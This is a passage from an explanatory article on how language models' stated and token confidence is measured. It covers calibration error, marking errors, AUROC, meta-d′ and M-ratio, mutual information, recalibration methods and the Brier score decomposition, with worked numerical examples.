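Stated confidence also depended on which accepted form of an answer the models were shown. In a separate experiment, Kim and Kang supplied answers and asked the models only for the probability that each was correct. On a trivia test, confidence averaged 0.114 higher for the standard form of a correct answer than for the first alternative form on the test's list of accepted answers.

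### When the marks are wrong

Kim and Kang also changed the rule for marking answers. Their normal rule accepts an answer if it contains a reference answer or is contained in one, while the stricter rule requires an exact match, ignoring differences such as capitalization. Across 15 settings, exact matching lowered average accuracy from 49.3% to 38.7%. When token confidence was read after the bare question, this moved the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence by 0.181, far more than any change of estimator did. The shift was large because lower accuracy was further from stated confidence, which was already too high, but closer to token confidence, which was mostly too low. When token confidence was read after the full prompt, both kinds of confidence were too high and their ECE worsened by similar amounts, so the difference moved by only 0.005.

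Strict marking can also be wrong. The first two versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* used an automated scorer that accepted a reply only if it was identical or very similar to an accepted answer. It often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, so "The capital of Australia is Canberra" could count as wrong if the accepted answer was "Canberra". When the author, Jon-Paul Cacioli, compared the scorer with 1,200 human judgments, he found that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The rates differed because some models write longer replies.

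Cacioli then changed the scorer to mark an answer correct if it contained an accepted answer. Measured accuracy rose for all four models, but by different amounts. Gemma-2's rose by 2.7 points, from 60.0% to 62.7%, while Mistral's rose by 13.3 points, from 42.7% to 56.0%. Mistral had narrowly been the least accurate of the four, but was now 8 points ahead of the base version of Llama-3. In the third version of the paper, Cacioli also withdrew a main finding that had depended on the original scoring.

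The paper reports no ECE values, but the effect of such an error on ECE can be calculated. Changing the mark on one answer changes the number correct in one bin by 1, so it changes the ECE by at most 1/N, where N is the total number of answers. Wrong marks on 13.3% of the answers can therefore change the ECE by at most 0.133. The change reaches this maximum when a model is overconfident in every bin. If a model had Mistral's accuracy, reported an average confidence of 0.90 and was overconfident in every bin, the old marks would give an ECE of 0.90 − 0.427 = 0.473, and the corrected marks would give 0.340. For an underconfident model, the same mistake would lower measured accuracy towards the model's confidence and make it look better calibrated.

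An error of 0.133 from marking is about twice the largest difference due to the choice of bins for either model in Dai and Wang's table, and collecting more answers won't reduce it. It can also distort comparisons between models, since the scorer penalized those that wrote longer answers. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU are less prone to this error because the marker only has to identify which option the model chose.

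Cacioli's new scorer still rejects some correct answers. When people checked 630 further answers from seven models, 18.4% of those the scorer had rejected were correct, and the rate varied between models by a factor of 2.4. If the average rate applied to Mistral, another 8% of its answers would be correct. Accepting any answer that contains the right words also lets some wrong answers pass, such as "either Sydney or Canberra", though Cacioli puts the rate of such false acceptances at only 1.4%. False acceptances would lower an overconfident model's ECE.

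## How metacognitive sensitivity is measured

AUROC, the usual measure of metacognitive sensitivity, compares the model's confidence in every right answer with its confidence in every wrong one. Each pair scores 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, 0.5 if the confidences are equal, and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the average score over all pairs.

Of the 200 invented answers used earlier to illustrate ECE, 153 are right and 47 are wrong, which makes 153 × 47 = 7,191 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

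| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Wrong answers with lower confidence | Score for each right answer | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 + 6/2 = 3 | 42 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 10 | 6 | 6 + 10/2 = 11 | 330 |
| 0.85 | 45 | 15 | 16 | 16 + 15/2 = 23.5 | 1,057.5 |
| 0.95 | 64 | 16 | 31 | 31 + 16/2 = 39 | 2,496 |
| All | 153 | 47 | | | 3,925.5 |

AUROC is 3,925.5 / 7,191 = 0.546. A model that chose its confidence at random would average 0.5, and one whose right answers all had higher confidence than its wrong ones would score 1. A score below 0.5 means the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong. For comparison, Steyvers and Peters report an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions.

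Of the 7,191 pairs, 29% are ties. If ties scored 0 instead of 0.5, the result would be 0.40, which looks worse than chance. Definitions written in words often omit the rule for ties, but it matters for language models because they use so few confidence values.

The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Each point on the curve comes from a confidence threshold, and answers at or above the threshold count as high-confidence. The type 2 hit rate is the share of right answers that are high-confidence, and the type 2 false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that are high-confidence. In the example, a threshold of 0.95 gives a hit rate of 0.42 and a false alarm rate of 0.34. A threshold of 0.85 gives 0.71 and 0.66, and a threshold of 0.75 gives 0.91 and 0.87. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for each threshold, with straight lines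 joining the points, and the area under it is again 0.546.

Memory researchers have often used another score, gamma, which leaves out ties. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by their sum. Suppose a model gave 199 of the 200 answers a confidence of 0.95 and one wrong answer 0.55. Gamma would be 1, its highest possible value, even though only one of the model's 47 mistakes got a lower confidence. AUROC would be 0.51. Fleming and Lau advise against gamma because it also changes with a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings.

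### Why AUROC rises with skill at the task

AUROC mixes skill at the task with skill at judging one's own answers, because someone who knows more about the task also has more information for judging each answer. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who guesses on every trial of a two-choice task. Half of the answers will be right, but only by luck, so the person has no information that could distinguish them from the wrong ones. AUROC will therefore be about 0.5, however good the person is at self-monitoring in general.

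In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on data from people who made two-choice visual judgments and rated their confidence. In three datasets with several levels of difficulty, AUROC was much higher on the easiest trials than on the hardest. The average difference was 2.29 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and researchers usually call 0.8 large.

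If one model has an AUROC of 0.80 and another has 0.66, the first may be better at monitoring itself, or it may only be better at the task. To tell which, a researcher needs to know what AUROC to expect from a given level of task skill. Researchers can calculate this for two-choice tasks using signal detection theory.

### Evidence, d′ and the ideal observer

When a model judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, the theory assumes that the sentence gives it some internal evidence, x, which tends to be higher for positive sentences. For each kind of sentence, x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two means is d′, so if zero is halfway between them, they lie at −d′/2 and +d′/2. The model makes mistakes because the distributions overlap.

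The model answers "positive" when x is above a cut-off, called the criterion. A researcher can't observe x, but can calculate d′ from the answers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, and the false alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. Both are type 1 rates, which means they describe the model's answers about the sentences rather than its confidence ratings. The function z converts a share into the matching position on a standard normal curve, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16% therefore has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

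Researchers use d′ instead of accuracy because d′ separates skill from a preference for one answer. If the same model answered "positive" more readily, its hit rate might rise to 93% and its false alarm rate to 31%. With equal numbers of each kind of sentence, its accuracy would fall from 84% to 81%, but d′ would still be about 2.

The evidence can also determine confidence. A value of x far from the criterion is more likely to mean a right answer than one close to it. If the two kinds of sentence are equally common and the criterion is at zero, the chance that the answer is right is

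1 / (1 + e^(−d′|x|))

With a d′ of 2, this gives 60% when x is 0.2 and 95% when x is 1.5. An ideal observer is one that bases its confidence on all of this evidence and nothing else. To give ratings from 1 to 5 instead of probabilities, it needs four confidence criteria on each side of the main one to separate the ratings.

The AUROC of such an observer depends on d′. The AUROC values below were calculated for an unbiased observer with a continuous confidence scale.

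| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three observers use their information perfectly, so the differences in AUROC come entirely from the task. If the model with an AUROC of 0.80 had a d′ of 2 and the model with an AUROC of 0.66 had a d′ of 1, the two could be equally good at monitoring themselves.

### Type 2 d′

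Type 2 d′ applies the formula for d′ to confidence ratings. After a threshold for high confidence is chosen, type 2 d′ is z of the type 2 hit rate minus z of the type 2 false alarm rate. It is not the same measure as meta-d′. Its value depends on the threshold, as the table shows for one ideal observer with a d′ of 2.

| Threshold for high confidence | Right answers above it | Wrong answers above it | Type 2 d′ |
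|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 92% | 67% | 0.97 |
| 0.73 | 82% | 42% | 1.12 |
| 0.88 | 59% | 14% | 1.30 |
| 0.98 | 19% | 0.9% | 1.50 |

The observer, its evidence and its answers are the same in every row. But a researcher who chose the top threshold for one model and the bottom threshold for another would conclude that the second model had over 50% more sensitivity.

The formula for d′ works only if the two groups it compares have normal distributions with equal spread. Fleming and Lau credit Galvin and colleagues (2003) with showing that when the type 1 evidence meets this condition, confidence in right and wrong answers does not. An unbiased observer is wrong when the evidence x falls on the wrong side of zero. Most of these values are close to zero, so confidence in wrong answers is mostly low, with a thin tail of higher values. Confidence in right answers has a distribution with a different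 shape and spread.

### How meta-d′ is fitted

Maniscalco and Lau introduced meta-d′ in 2012 as the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The shapes of the two confidence distributions make type 2 d′ fail, but the theory predicts those shapes exactly, and meta-d′ uses that prediction. For a given d′ and criterion, an ideal observer can produce only one type 2 curve, and the curves for different values of d′ never cross. Every row in the table above lies on the curve for d′ = 2, so meta-d′ is 2 whichever threshold the researcher uses.

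The usual calculation has four steps.

1. Calculate d′ and the criterion from the model's choices.
2. Count how often the model gave each confidence rating, separately for right and wrong answers and for each of the two choices.
3. Try a value of meta-d′ and a set of confidence criteria, and work out how often an ideal observer with those values would give each rating.
4. Adjust the values until the observed counts are as probable as possible, keeping the main criterion in the same position relative to meta-d′ as it was relative to d′.

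A Bayesian version by Fleming, *HMeta-d*, gives a range of plausible values instead of a single best fit.

Since d′ and meta-d′ have the same units, a researcher can divide one by the other:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If a model has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4, its M-ratio is 0.7. Its confidence ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.4. Fleming and Lau describe this as 70% efficiency, with 30% of the evidence behind the decision lost by the time of the rating. An ideal observer has an M-ratio of 1, but the ratio can be higher if more information arrives after the choice, as when a person realizes they have just pressed the wrong button.

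### Doubts about M-ratio

M-ratio should not depend on how hard the task is or on how freely someone gives high ratings. In Rahnev's data, it seems to depend only slightly on difficulty. Its average effect size between the hardest and easiest trials was −0.18, compared with 2.29 for AUROC and 2.47 for meta-d′. The negative value means that dividing meta-d′ by d′ slightly overcorrects for difficulty. Subtracting d′ overcorrects more, with an effect size of −0.58. In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos also found that M-ratio depends on task performance, but much less than meta-d′ − d′ does.

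To test the second requirement, Rahnev recoded people's confidence ratings to make them generally higher or lower. Higher ratings increased M-ratio, with an effect size of 0.27, and increased AUROC more, with an effect size of 0.51, although Fleming and Lau had described AUROC as free of this bias in theory. One likely reason is that recoding merges some ratings and so changes which answers share a rating.

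M-ratio is also unstable when d′ is small. An error of 0.1 in meta-d′ changes the ratio by 0.5 when d′ is 0.2, but by only 0.05 when d′ is 2. Rahnev recommends tasks with a d′ above 1, or about 69% accuracy, and at least 100 trials. Even with 400 trials, M-ratios measured in the same people on different days had a reliability of only 0.42, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

A more serious problem for tests of language models is that they usually mix easy and hard questions. Suppose a model answers the easy half correctly with high confidence and guesses on the hard half with low confidence, getting half of those right. Its overall accuracy is 75%, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.35. Two thirds of its right answers have high confidence and none of its wrong ones do, which is a better separation than an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.35 could achieve. Its M-ratio would therefore be above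 1, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right guesses from wrong ones. Rahnev notes that combining difficulty levels can inflate the score, and advises against assuming that an M-ratio below 1 means information was lost or that one above 1 means it was gained.

He still recommends M-ratio as the default, because none of the other 16 measures was clearly better across all the tests. His data all come from people making visual judgments, so they don't establish how large these effects are in language models.

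### Three language models on three two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean argue that studies of language models should use meta-d′ wherever possible, and they compared it with AUROC on three models: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. GPT-5 ran at its default "medium" reasoning effort and DeepSeek in its non-thinking mode. Each model did three tasks:

- **Task A:** decide whether a sentence or part of one is positive or negative.
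- **Task B:** decide whether a sentence comes from speech or writing.
- **Task C:** decide whether someone has deleted a "the" from a sentence.

Each sentence went into a new conversation, and the prompt asked for both the choice and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Tasks B and C had 10,000 trials per model. Task A had 20,000 because the models rarely made mistakes on it, and mistakes are needed to estimate how confident a model is when it is wrong. A d′ of 3.2 means about 95% accuracy, so 20,000 sentences produce only about 1,000 mistakes.

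| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| A | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| A | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| B | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| B | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| C | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| C | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
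| C | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are below 1 by more than chance would explain. They range from 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings carried much but not all of the available information. Sentences within a dataset vary in difficulty, which may have inflated these figures.

With so many trials, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The Servajeans therefore called a difference practically significant only if its whole confidence interval lay beyond a minimum size of 0.05, for both AUROC and the logarithm of M-ratio.

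AUROC and M-ratio mostly agreed when used to compare models on the same task. The theory predicts this for tasks A and B, where the models had similar values of d′. In task C, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice as high as the other models', and GPT-5 still ranked first on both measures. Its lead in AUROC was large (0.77 against 0.57 and 0.55), but the evidence for a practically significant lead in M-ratio was inconclusive.

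The measures disagreed more when the Servajeans compared the same model across tasks. DeepSeek's AUROC fell from 0.80 in task A to 0.57 in task C, which suggests that its self-monitoring almost disappeared, but its M-ratio was nearly the same in both tasks (0.69 and 0.71). GPT-5's M-ratio also stayed about the same, while its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. Only Mistral's M-ratio changed significantly, falling from 0.90 in task A to 0.77 in B and 0.69 in C. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9.

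The Servajeans also describe a case where AUROC and M-ratio lead to opposite conclusions. DeepSeek on task A has a higher AUROC than Mistral on task B (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). They picked this pair to illustrate the problem, and someone choosing a model wouldn't normally compare models on different tasks.

They attribute this reversal to the difference in d′, but part of the gap in AUROC probably comes from ties. When a model gives many answers the same rating, more pairs of correct and incorrect answers tie, and its AUROC moves towards 0.5. The models used the full confidence scale only in task A. With continuous ratings, an unbiased ideal observer would have an AUROC of about 0.83 with DeepSeek's meta-d′ of 2.25 and about 0.77 with Mistral's 1.77. This gap of 0.06 is less than half the observed gap of 0.14.

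Meta-d′ is less affected because the theory supplies the shape of the whole curve, even where there are few points to fit, but the result then depends more on the theory. In task C, Mistral used essentially two of the five ratings, which amounts to one threshold. The 95% interval for its M-ratio runs from 0.58 to 0.81, despite 10,000 trials.

In task A, DeepSeek and Mistral were right less than half the time when they gave the lowest rating, so they would have done better on those sentences by switching to the other answer. This is inconsistent with an ideal observer that has an unbiased criterion. The Servajeans say certain positions of the criteria can explain the result, which affected less than 2% of trials for either model.

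In a second set of experiments, they tested whether the models would adjust their choices to risk. The prompt described one of the two answers as high-risk, and they measured how far the criterion moved. GPT-5 became more cautious about the risky answer in all three tasks. In task A, its criterion moved from −0.63 when one answer was risky to 0.93 when the other was. DeepSeek's moved only from 0.14 to 0.31. They didn't ask the models for confidence ratings, so these experiments measure whether a model acts on its uncertainty, not how well it reports that uncertainty.

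### Open-ended questions

The Servajeans' tasks suit meta-d′ because each has two kinds of sentence and two possible answers. Many tests of language models have neither, and Cacioli argues in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that M-ratio loses its meaning for open-ended questions.

A two-choice task, in which the model sorts sentences into two categories, produces two tables of counts. The first counts the model's choices for each kind of sentence and gives d′. The second counts right and wrong answers at each confidence level and gives meta-d′. With a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?", the model isn't choosing between two categories, so there is no hit rate or false alarm rate, and only the second table can be made.

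Researchers can still run meta-d′ software on the data by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus, and high and low confidence as the two responses. But d′ then becomes z(share of right answers with high confidence) minus z(share of wrong answers with high confidence), which is type 2 d′. The software computes meta-d′ from the same counts. If the confidence values for right and wrong answers followed normal distributions with equal spread, d′ and meta-d′ would be equal, and M-ratio would be 1 for any model, however poor its self-monitoring.

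Cacioli used this method in an earlier version of his paper and later withdrew it. The M-ratios from his data had a rank correlation of 0.95 with a measure of how the spread of confidence differed between wrong and right answers. The differences in M-ratio between models therefore reflected the shapes of their confidence distributions rather than their metacognitive efficiency.

The Servajeans accept that relabelling answers as right or wrong may break some of the method's assumptions. Cacioli argues that the ratio is uninformative even when all the assumptions hold.

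Multiple-choice questions with four options don't fit the two-choice theory either, which matters for the meta-d′ figures that Dai and Wang report. One way to avoid this is to turn each question into a choice between two options, as Wang and colleagues did in a study that Liu and colleagues describe. But this changes the task, because a model that can rule out one wrong option may not be able to rule out three.

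### Mutual information

Cacioli replaced M-ratio with a measure that needs only confidence and correctness. Dayan (2023) introduced it in *Metacognitive Information Theory*. It starts with the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, measured as entropy. If a share p of the answers is right, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when half the answers are right, and 0 when all or none are. The next step is to calculate the entropy separately for the answers at each confidence level and take the average, weighted by the number of answers. The difference between the overall entropy and this average is the mutual information between confidence and correctness. Cacioli divides it by the overall entropy:

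normalized information = mutual information / entropy of correctness

The result is 0 if confidence says nothing about correctness and 1 if it removes all doubt.

In one of Dayan's examples, a person judged which way a striped patch was tilted and was right on 855 of 998 trials. The entropy of whether an answer was right is therefore 0.593 bits. The person was right on 415 of 420 trials with high confidence and 440 of 578 with low confidence. The entropies for these two groups are 0.093 and 0.793 bits, and their weighted average is about 0.499. The mutual information between confidence and accuracy is the difference, 0.094 bits. Dividing this by 0.593 gives 0.16, which means that knowing the person's confidence removes 16% of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right.

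For the 200 invented answers, the overall entropy is 0.787 bits and the average entropy within confidence levels is 0.783 bits, so the mutual information is 0.004 bits, or 0.005 when normalized. This is not evidence of sensitivity, because randomly shuffling the confidence reports among the answers would give an average of about 0.011 bits. Shuffling still leaves small chance differences in accuracy between the levels, and these raise the mutual information above zero. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling his data 2,000 times and subtracting the average result.

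Mutual information doesn't depend on whether confidence is higher for right answers or for wrong ones. A model that gave its lowest ratings to right answers and its highest to wrong ones could score 1. Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, notes that swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" doesn't change such measures. Researchers therefore also need to check that AUROC is above 0.5.

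The score also tends to rise with the number of confidence levels. Dayan considers this an advantage, because a person who can tell an 80–85% chance of being right from an 85–90% chance deserves credit for it. But it makes it harder to compare models that use different numbers of confidence values, or confidence scales with different numbers of steps.

Cacioli cites Fitousi to support using the measure for tasks with many possible answers, but Fitousi writes that Dayan's version is "not readily applicable" to a task with four stimuli and four responses, and he proposes a version that includes the stimulus. The calculation works for any task with answers marked right or wrong, so the disagreement is about what the result means. On Cacioli's data, the measure ranked the models in the same order as AUROC.

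Most importantly, normalized information doesn't correct for skill at the task the way M-ratio does. The ideal observers with d′ values of 1, 2 and 3 all have an M-ratio of 1, but their normalized information would be about 0.06, 0.19 and 0.32. Dividing by the entropy adjusts for how many answers are right, but not for how much evidence the observer had about each one. A score of 0.19 could therefore come from an ideal observer with a d′ of 2, or from an observer with a d′ of 3 whose confidence doesn't reflect all of its evidence.

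Dayan offers a second version that divides by the mutual information expected from an ideal observer, but this requires d′, which open-ended questions don't provide. For people, Fleming and Lau describe another approach: adjusting the difficulty until performance is equal, then comparing AUROCs. A researcher could do something similar with language models by choosing questions on which the models have the same accuracy. This would remove the most obvious difference in skill, but two models with the same accuracy can still differ in how much evidence they have about each answer.

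## Why a model can be good at one and poor at the other

ECE depends on the values of the confidence reports, while AUROC depends only on their order. Subtracting 0.3 from every report would probably change a model's ECE a lot but leave its AUROC the same. A model can therefore have a low ECE even if the order of its reports doesn't help separate correct answers from incorrect ones, or a high ECE even if the order separates them perfectly.

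Cacioli illustrates both cases in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* with two invented models. Model A reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. Model B reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and it is right 80% of the time.

All of A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so its ECE is 0. But every right answer ties with every wrong one, so its AUROC is 0.5. B's AUROC is 1, because all its right answers have higher confidence than all its wrong ones. Its ECE is 0.16:

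| B's confidence | Share of answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Added to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 1 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | +0.60 | 0.12 |

Cacioli concludes that ECE "rewards the wrong model", since only B's reports show which answers to trust. However, A is more accurate, so the better choice depends on how many answers the user can check. Without any checks, A's user has 90 right answers out of 100 and B's has 80. If each can check and correct 20 answers, B's user picks the 20 with low confidence and ends up with 100 right answers. A's user has to pick at random, finds about 2 of the 10 mistakes, and ends up with 92. B becomes the better choice once the user can check about 12 of the 100 answers.

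Servajean and Servajean describe a more extreme case, in which confidence is always 100% for right answers and 99% for wrong ones. AUROC is again 1, since a gap of one point separates right answers from wrong ones as well as a gap of 35. They call the calibration poor because answers given 99% confidence are always wrong. The ECE is 0.99 times the share of wrong answers, or 0.198 if accuracy is 80%. But if accuracy were 99%, the ECE would be only about 0.01, and the model would look well calibrated even though every answer given 99% confidence would still be wrong.

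### What relabelling can repair

Someone who knows how B behaves can read its 95% as 100% and its 60% as 0%, which brings its ECE to 0 and leaves its AUROC at 1. Replacing A's 90% with another number can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because they would all still have the same number. A user would need information that A's reports don't contain to tell them apart.

The same is true of less extreme models. In the example with 200 invented answers, the model reported confidences of 0.55, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and its accuracy at those values was 0.70, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.80. Replacing each report with the accuracy at that value reduces the ECE from 0.105 to 0, but the AUROC remains 0.546. The two middle groups now have the same confidence, which doesn't change the AUROC because the model was equally accurate in both.

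Li and Steyvers write in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) that developers can often improve a model's calibration after training, but that improving its sensitivity usually requires changing the architecture or the training.

The one exception is a model that is always more confident when wrong than when right. Its AUROC would be 0, and reversing the confidence scale would raise it to 1, because its confidence reports already separated right answers from wrong ones, but in the wrong direction.

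### Three methods of recalibration

In practice, nobody knows in advance how accurate a model is at each confidence value. Researchers estimate it from answers they have already marked, then use the result to adjust the model's confidence in new answers. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, compared three standard methods for doing this with stated confidence. Two of them use the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds:

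logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c))

The function σ reverses this and turns a logit back into a probability.

- **Temperature scaling** replaces c with σ(logit(c) / T), where T is a positive number chosen to fit the marked answers.
- **Platt scaling** replaces c with σ(a × logit(c) + b), which has two numbers to fit.
- **Isotonic regression** fits a series of steps that never go down. Where a higher report has lower accuracy than the one below it, the method merges the two.

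A temperature above 1 moves every report towards 0.5. A temperature of 2, for instance, changes 0.95 to 0.81 and 0.60 to 0.55. No temperature can move a report from one side of 0.5 to the other, so this method can't correct model B's reports of 0.60, which should be 0. The best temperature only reduces B's ECE from 0.16 to about 0.14. Platt scaling can bring B's two values arbitrarily close to 1 and 0, because b can shift reports past 0.5.

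Shen proves a general version of this limit. If all of a model's reports are above 0.5 and its accuracy is below 0.5, its mean confidence stays above 0.5 at any temperature. ECE is at least the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so it exceeds 0.5 minus the accuracy.

Shen tested eleven small open models on a science exam and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. For each of the 22 combinations of model and test, he fitted the recalibration methods on 200 graded questions and scored them on the rest. In eight combinations, the best temperature was the highest he allowed. One of these was Gemma3-1B on the science exam, where it got 25.5% of the questions right. Its ECE was 0.687 before recalibration, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling.

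Gemma3-1B's AUROC was 0.516 both before and after Platt scaling. After scaling, the model was much like model A. Its mean confidence was close to its accuracy, but its confidence scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Shen also proves that AUROC stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the reports. Temperature scaling always preserves it, but Platt scaling does so only if its slope, a, is positive, as it was in all 22 of Shen's cases. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) asked a model to verify its own answers to arithmetic problems and took the probability of "True" as its confidence. Platt scaling reduced the ECE by 45%, but the fitted slope was −0.30, which reversed the confidence ranking of the answers. The model was right on 94% of the problems, so there were probably too few mistakes to estimate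 the slope well.

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two confidence values, but it can make them equal. In Shen's study, it reduced the number of distinct values from 20.2 to 5.3 on average, and in the worst cases to one, as with model A.

These ties don't reduce AUROC on the answers used to fit the map. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the new ROC curve is the convex hull of the old one, so the new curve never lies below the old. Suppose a model gets 6 of 10 answers right at 0.90 and 5 of 10 right at 0.95. Isotonic regression merges the two groups, and AUROC rises from 0.45 to 0.50. But the lower accuracy at 0.95 may have been due to chance. If the model is really more accurate at 0.95, merging the values loses information that would help rank new answers.

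Ties also limit where a user can set a threshold. If a model uses only five confidence values and gives the lowest to a third of its answers, a user who can check only a tenth of the answers has to pick them at random from that third.

"Temperature scaling" also refers to a different calculation for classifiers that output a probability for every option. It rescales all the probabilities together, so the change in the top one depends on the others. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) shows that the confidence in two answers can therefore change by different amounts even if it was similar at first, which may change their order. This can't happen with Shen's version, because a stated confidence is a single number.

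### Recalibration on new questions

A map fitted on one set of questions can make calibration worse on another. Ma and colleagues tested this with token confidence, measured as the average probability of the tokens in each answer. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 82% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on 35% of a harder set, GSMHard. It was overconfident on both.

| Map fitted on | Tested on | ECE before | After isotonic regression | After temperature scaling |
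|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| GSMHard | GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |

The map fitted on the easier set lowered confidence somewhat, which helped on the harder set but not enough. The map fitted on the harder set lowered confidence far too much for the easier set, where the model was mostly right. Changing the model could worsen calibration more than changing the questions. When Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to another model's answers on GSM8K and applied it to Llama's answers on the same test, Llama's ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.624.

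Shen found a similar problem with stated confidence. Across the 14 combinations of model and test that temperature scaling could handle, a single temperature gave a mean ECE of 0.157. Using a separate temperature for each test barely lowered the mean, to 0.155, but using one for each combination lowered it to 0.072.

Even a map fitted on the same model and test it is applied to can add error if the model is already well calibrated. In Shen's results, Qwen2.5-14B's ECE on the science exam rose from 0.023 to 0.033 with Platt scaling and to 0.028 with isotonic regression. This is an exception to Shen's statement that both methods improved calibration in every case.

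### How spread determines sensitivity in calibrated models

Calibration and sensitivity are not completely independent. Once a model is perfectly calibrated, the spread of its reports determines its AUROC.

Two perfectly calibrated models, each with an ECE of 0, can both be right 80% of the time but have different AUROCs. If the first reports 0.9 for half its answers and 0.7 for the other half, its AUROC is 0.656. If the second reports 1.0 for half and 0.6 for the other half, its AUROC is 0.8125.

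The reason is easiest to see by comparing two answers picked at random, with confidence c and a lower confidence c′. If the model is calibrated, the chance that the first is right and the second wrong is c(1 − c′). The chance of the opposite is c′(1 − c). The difference between these two chances is c − c′, so the further apart the reports are, the more often the order is correct. Averaging over all pairs gives

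AUROC = 1/2 + (average distance between two reports) / (4p(1 − p))

where p is the model's accuracy. In the first model, two random reports are 0.2 apart half the time and equal the other half, an average distance of 0.1. With p = 0.8, the bottom of the fraction is 0.64, and 0.5 + 0.1/0.64 = 0.656. The second model's average distance is 0.2, which gives 0.8125.

A calibrated model's AUROC can therefore be calculated from its confidence reports alone. It is 0.5 only if all the reports are the same. It is 1 only if every report is 0 or 1, as *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (2023) explains for models that predict patients' risk of disease. Model B has an AUROC of 1 with reports of 0.95 and 0.60, so it can't be calibrated.

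The formula also shows that the same spread of reports gives a higher AUROC when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. For evenly spread risks, *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (2021) gives an example in which the AUROC is 0.668 with a mean risk of 0.01 but only 0.507 with a mean of 0.5. The formula gives the same figures when the risks span two percentage points in both cases. A calibrated language model with reports spread evenly from 0.98 to 1.00 would also have an AUROC of 0.668, although its reports would look almost identical to a user.

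A model can't gain sensitivity just by spreading out its confidence reports. If a model that is right 80% of the time reported confidence of 1.0 on a random half of its answers and 0.6 on the rest, it would be right 80% of the time in both groups. Its AUROC would be 0.5 and its ECE would rise to 0.2.

### The three parts of the Brier score

The Brier score averages the squared difference between confidence and correctness, so lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into three parts:

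Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, group the answers by their exact confidence value. If a share w_k of the answers has confidence c_k and accuracy a_k, and the overall accuracy is p, then

- reliability = Σ w_k (c_k − a_k)²
- resolution = Σ w_k (a_k − p)²
- uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Reliability measures calibration error, so 0 is the best value, despite the name. It resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence values. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right.

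For model A, reliability and resolution are both 0, so the Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For model B, reliability is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.074. Resolution is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. B's Brier score is therefore 0.074 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.074.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
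|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
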